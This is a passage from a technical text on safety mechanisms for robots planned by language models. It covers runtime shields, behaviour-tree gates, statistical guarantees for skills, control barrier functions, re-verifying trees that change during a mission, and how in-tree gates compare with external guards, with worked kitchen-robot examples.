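Rodríguez and Sánchez tested four simulated robots in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps per scenario.

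| Source of the commands | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| a human operator | 495 | 0 |
| a language model acting as planner | 560 | 0 |
| the same planner, with explanations of earlier corrections | 356 | 0 |

The shield took about 0.1 ms per step, and the robot had 20 ms for each step. (The translation by the language model reportedly took 3.6 ms. That is surprisingly fast, given that the much smaller model on Hübel and colleagues' robot needed more than three seconds to choose an action.)

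The zeros confirm that the shield enforced its rules, but the simulator also stayed within the shield's assumptions. For example, the shield assumes that the slope changes by at most two levels per step, and the simulator never changed it by more. A real robot could break that assumption by stepping off a kerb. Rodríguez and Sánchez haven't yet tested the shield on a physical robot.

They also do not report how often the robot completed a task. In a separate test with vague or playful commands, the shield changed about 7% of commands, and the average speed fell from level 11 to level 7.

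The kitchen's 12-state winning set could serve as a shield in the same way. If the driving skill issued a command to start moving while a person was in the "close" band, the shield would replace it with "stay stopped". The language model could then write any tree, as long as every speed command passed through the shield. This shield would not enforce the hob rule unless engineers added the hob to its model.

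### Guarantees for individual skills

Gates and shields work only if the skill complies with them. In Hübel and colleagues' system, each skill is a small behaviour tree with fixed guards, and the language model can choose only a skill and its parameters. At each tick, a skill continues only if all its guards succeed.

Hübel and colleagues tested this on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. They intervened nine times while it was walking, using operator interruptions, timeouts and a simulated low battery. The commanded speed reached zero a median of 19 ms after the robot's software accepted the intervention. In the interruption and timeout trials, the language model chose its next action only after 3.2 to 3.9 seconds. At 0.5 m/s, the kitchen robot covers about 1 cm in 19 ms and 1.6 m in 3.2 seconds.

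The 19 ms doesn't include the time to detect a person, and the robot's legs take longer than 19 ms to come to rest. An engineer therefore has to measure the whole delay from when a person appears until the base is still.

Benton, Solowjow and Akella (2023), in *Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition*, list what must be specified for a skill before anyone can verify it: its parameters, a rule for which parameters are valid in the current situation, a controller that moves the robot, and the region where the robot will be when it finishes. They call a skill specified this way a motion primitive. For DriveToTable, the parameters might be a destination and a speed. The rule would reject a destination the robot can't reach, and the final region might be within 5 cm of the table.

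A language model connects these primitives into a graph. The researchers then run the result many times from random starting points and check that every primitive ends in its declared region. If all N independent runs succeed, the behaviour will succeed in at least a share 1 − ε of cases, with confidence

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

Benton and colleagues' robot arm scooped sand between containers successfully 59 times in a row, so they could claim a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were below 95%, the chance of 59 straight successes would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. In simulation, 100 successful runs of an exploration task gave 99.4% confidence in the same minimum rate, and 2,000 further runs also succeeded.

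This statistical guarantee is much weaker than a proof about every run. A robot that makes 50 deliveries a day with a 95% success rate would still fail two or three times a day on average. To claim a success rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, an engineer would need 2,995 runs without a failure. The runs also have to resemble real use, so tests in an empty kitchen would not justify the same claim about deliveries during a family dinner.

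Benton and colleagues checked only where each primitive ends. If DriveToTable passed 0.3 m from someone and then stopped correctly at the table, the run would count as a success. For the kitchen, the test has to measure the robot's distance from people throughout the journey.

### Control barrier functions

A gate turns driving on or off, but a control barrier function can limit the speed gradually. The engineer chooses a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. A filter then permits only commands that satisfy

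dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, so the state can't leave the set.

Suppose the robot drives straight towards a person who is standing still at distance d. With h = d − 0.5, h falls at the robot's speed v. If α(h) = h, with time in seconds, the condition becomes

v ≤ d − 0.5.

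The robot may drive at 0.5 m/s when the person is 1 m away and at 0.2 m/s when they are 0.7 m away, and it must stop at 0.5 m. The filter leaves the driving skill's command unchanged if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that does.

If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the condition becomes v ≤ d − 2.1. Once they are closer than 2.1 m, the robot can satisfy the condition only by reversing, which is impossible with a wall behind it. Stopping would satisfy the kitchen constraint but not this condition, so the engineer needs a safe set that also depends on the robot's speed. The filter must also allow for limited braking, which the overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) treats separately.

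The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that guarantees for continuous time don't automatically hold when a filter acts at intervals or after a delay. Suppose an engineer chooses the steeper function α(h) = 20h, and the filter runs ten times a second. At 0.53 m from a person standing still, the speed limit is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 m/s. If the robot drives towards the person at 0.5 m/s until the next check, it ends up 0.48 m away. According to *Physical AI*, a filter also needs up-to-date state estimates with known error limits, and a fallback for when it can't find a solution.

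These filters have worked on physical robots. In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024), a robot received a constant command to accelerate down a hallway full of obstacles. A filter running 20 times a second steered it around them and stopped it in front of the last one. In a forest, the filter also prevented collisions while a person tried to steer the robot into trees. These two demonstrations don't establish a failure rate.

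Özkahraman and Ögren (2020), in *Combining Control Barrier Functions and Behavior Trees for Multi-Agent Underwater Coverage Missions*, connect the filter to the structure of the tree. They use trees of the form

Sequence(Fallback(C₁, A₁), …, Fallback(Cₙ, Aₙ)),

in which each action Aᵢ makes its condition Cᵢ true. Each condition has its own barrier function. While an action runs, the filter protects all the conditions to its left, so a later task can't undo an earlier one. If the conditions never conflict and each action achieves its own within a time T, the tree satisfies all n conditions within nT.

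When conditions conflict, the filter drops them, starting with the lowest priority, until some command satisfies the rest. In one simulation, a vehicle had to reach a goal without colliding, running out of battery or entering an area it should preferably avoid. When it avoided collisions and the area but ignored the battery limit, it took a detour and its battery ran out. With a plain behaviour tree and no barrier functions, it kept entering and leaving the area until the battery ran out. With the tree and barrier functions combined, it stopped avoiding the area and reached the goal without collision.

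The order of the conditions is therefore a safety decision. If the kitchen tree put the battery before the distance to people, the filter could let the robot get too close to someone in order to save the battery. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* presents the same method and concludes that a safety condition placed first will never be violated. That is true only if some command can satisfy the condition, and the robot with its back to the wall has no such command. Özkahraman and Ögren tested the method only in simulation, with vehicles that could change speed instantly.

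### When the tree changes during a mission

If the table is full, the generator may write a new tree while the robot is standing in the kitchen with the pan. The old proof doesn't cover the new tree, and a new proof may take too long. Ingrand needed about 1 hour 16 minutes to list the reachable states of a drone's tree, and over an hour and a half for a tree from Nav2, a navigation system. He concludes that model checking isn't possible when a planner changes trees as the robot runs. His tool can translate and compile a new tree almost instantly, so the robot could start running it long before anyone had verified it.

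BehaVerify can check some trees in seconds, so the waiting time depends on the tool and the model. Even during a short wait, the robot has to do something safe, and the engineer has to decide what to recheck.

| What changes | What has to be checked again |
|---|---|
| the task, under a fixed guard that has its own proof | the new task obeys the speed limit, doesn't overwrite the guard's variables and can't move the base outside the guard |
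| the whole tree, including its gates | every formula, starting from the robot's current state |
| a skill's parameters, such as a higher speed | the trigger distance and every formula that depends on it |
| the set of skills | the new skill, its model and every formula it could affect |
| the environment, such as a dog coming in | the environment model, the formulas and every tree in use |

The starting state is easy to get wrong. A proof that assumes the robot starts at the hob with an empty gripper doesn't apply if the robot is already carrying the pan.

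The system also has to halt the old skill before it starts the new tree. Otherwise DriveToTable may keep running with no gate above it. Monitors have to keep their state from one tree to the next. If a rule allows the robot to cross the hallway only once, a monitor that restarts with each new tree will allow one crossing per tree.

Hübel and colleagues avoid much of this work by keeping the skills and their guards fixed, so a new decision by the language model doesn't change either. But developers have to write and test every new skill in advance, and the guards don't enforce rules about the order of skills unless someone adds those rules.

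### Gates in the tree and guards outside it

An external guard still works if the generator leaves out a gate, while a gate can have an alternative task beside it. The two also differ in how fast they react, which actions they cover and what happens when a sensor fails.

| | Gate in the tree | Shield or filter between the tree and the motors |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before it reacts | up to one tick, or 0.1 s in the kitchen | up to one control step, such as 0.02 s in SafeTap |
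| Actions it covers | those the generator or program has gated | every command that passes through it |
| Failure of a shared sensor | the gate stays open | the guard permits the movement |

In the kitchen, the faster control step would reduce the gap lost between checks from 0.21 m to about 0.04 m. But if the camera produces only ten images a second, the shield will use the same image for five steps in a row, which removes most of that advantage. Timing matters even more for guards that check only the plan. RoboGuard, for instance, approves a plan before the robot starts, so it can't react to someone who walks in later.

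An external guard covers the charging routine only if the routine's commands pass through the guard. If the manufacturer's software sends them directly to the motors, neither a gate nor a shield will stop the robot. A sensor connected to the motor controller can still stop it, because the sensor acts after the software has chosen a command.

A separate sensor of this kind also reduces shared failures. Suppose the camera and a distance sensor each miss one person in a thousand. If their errors were independent, both would miss only one person in a million. Engineers can't assume independence, but they can choose sensors that work differently and test them together in steam, darkness and glare.

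No extra sensor will correct a gap in the specification, such as the missing dog, if the gate and the guard share it.
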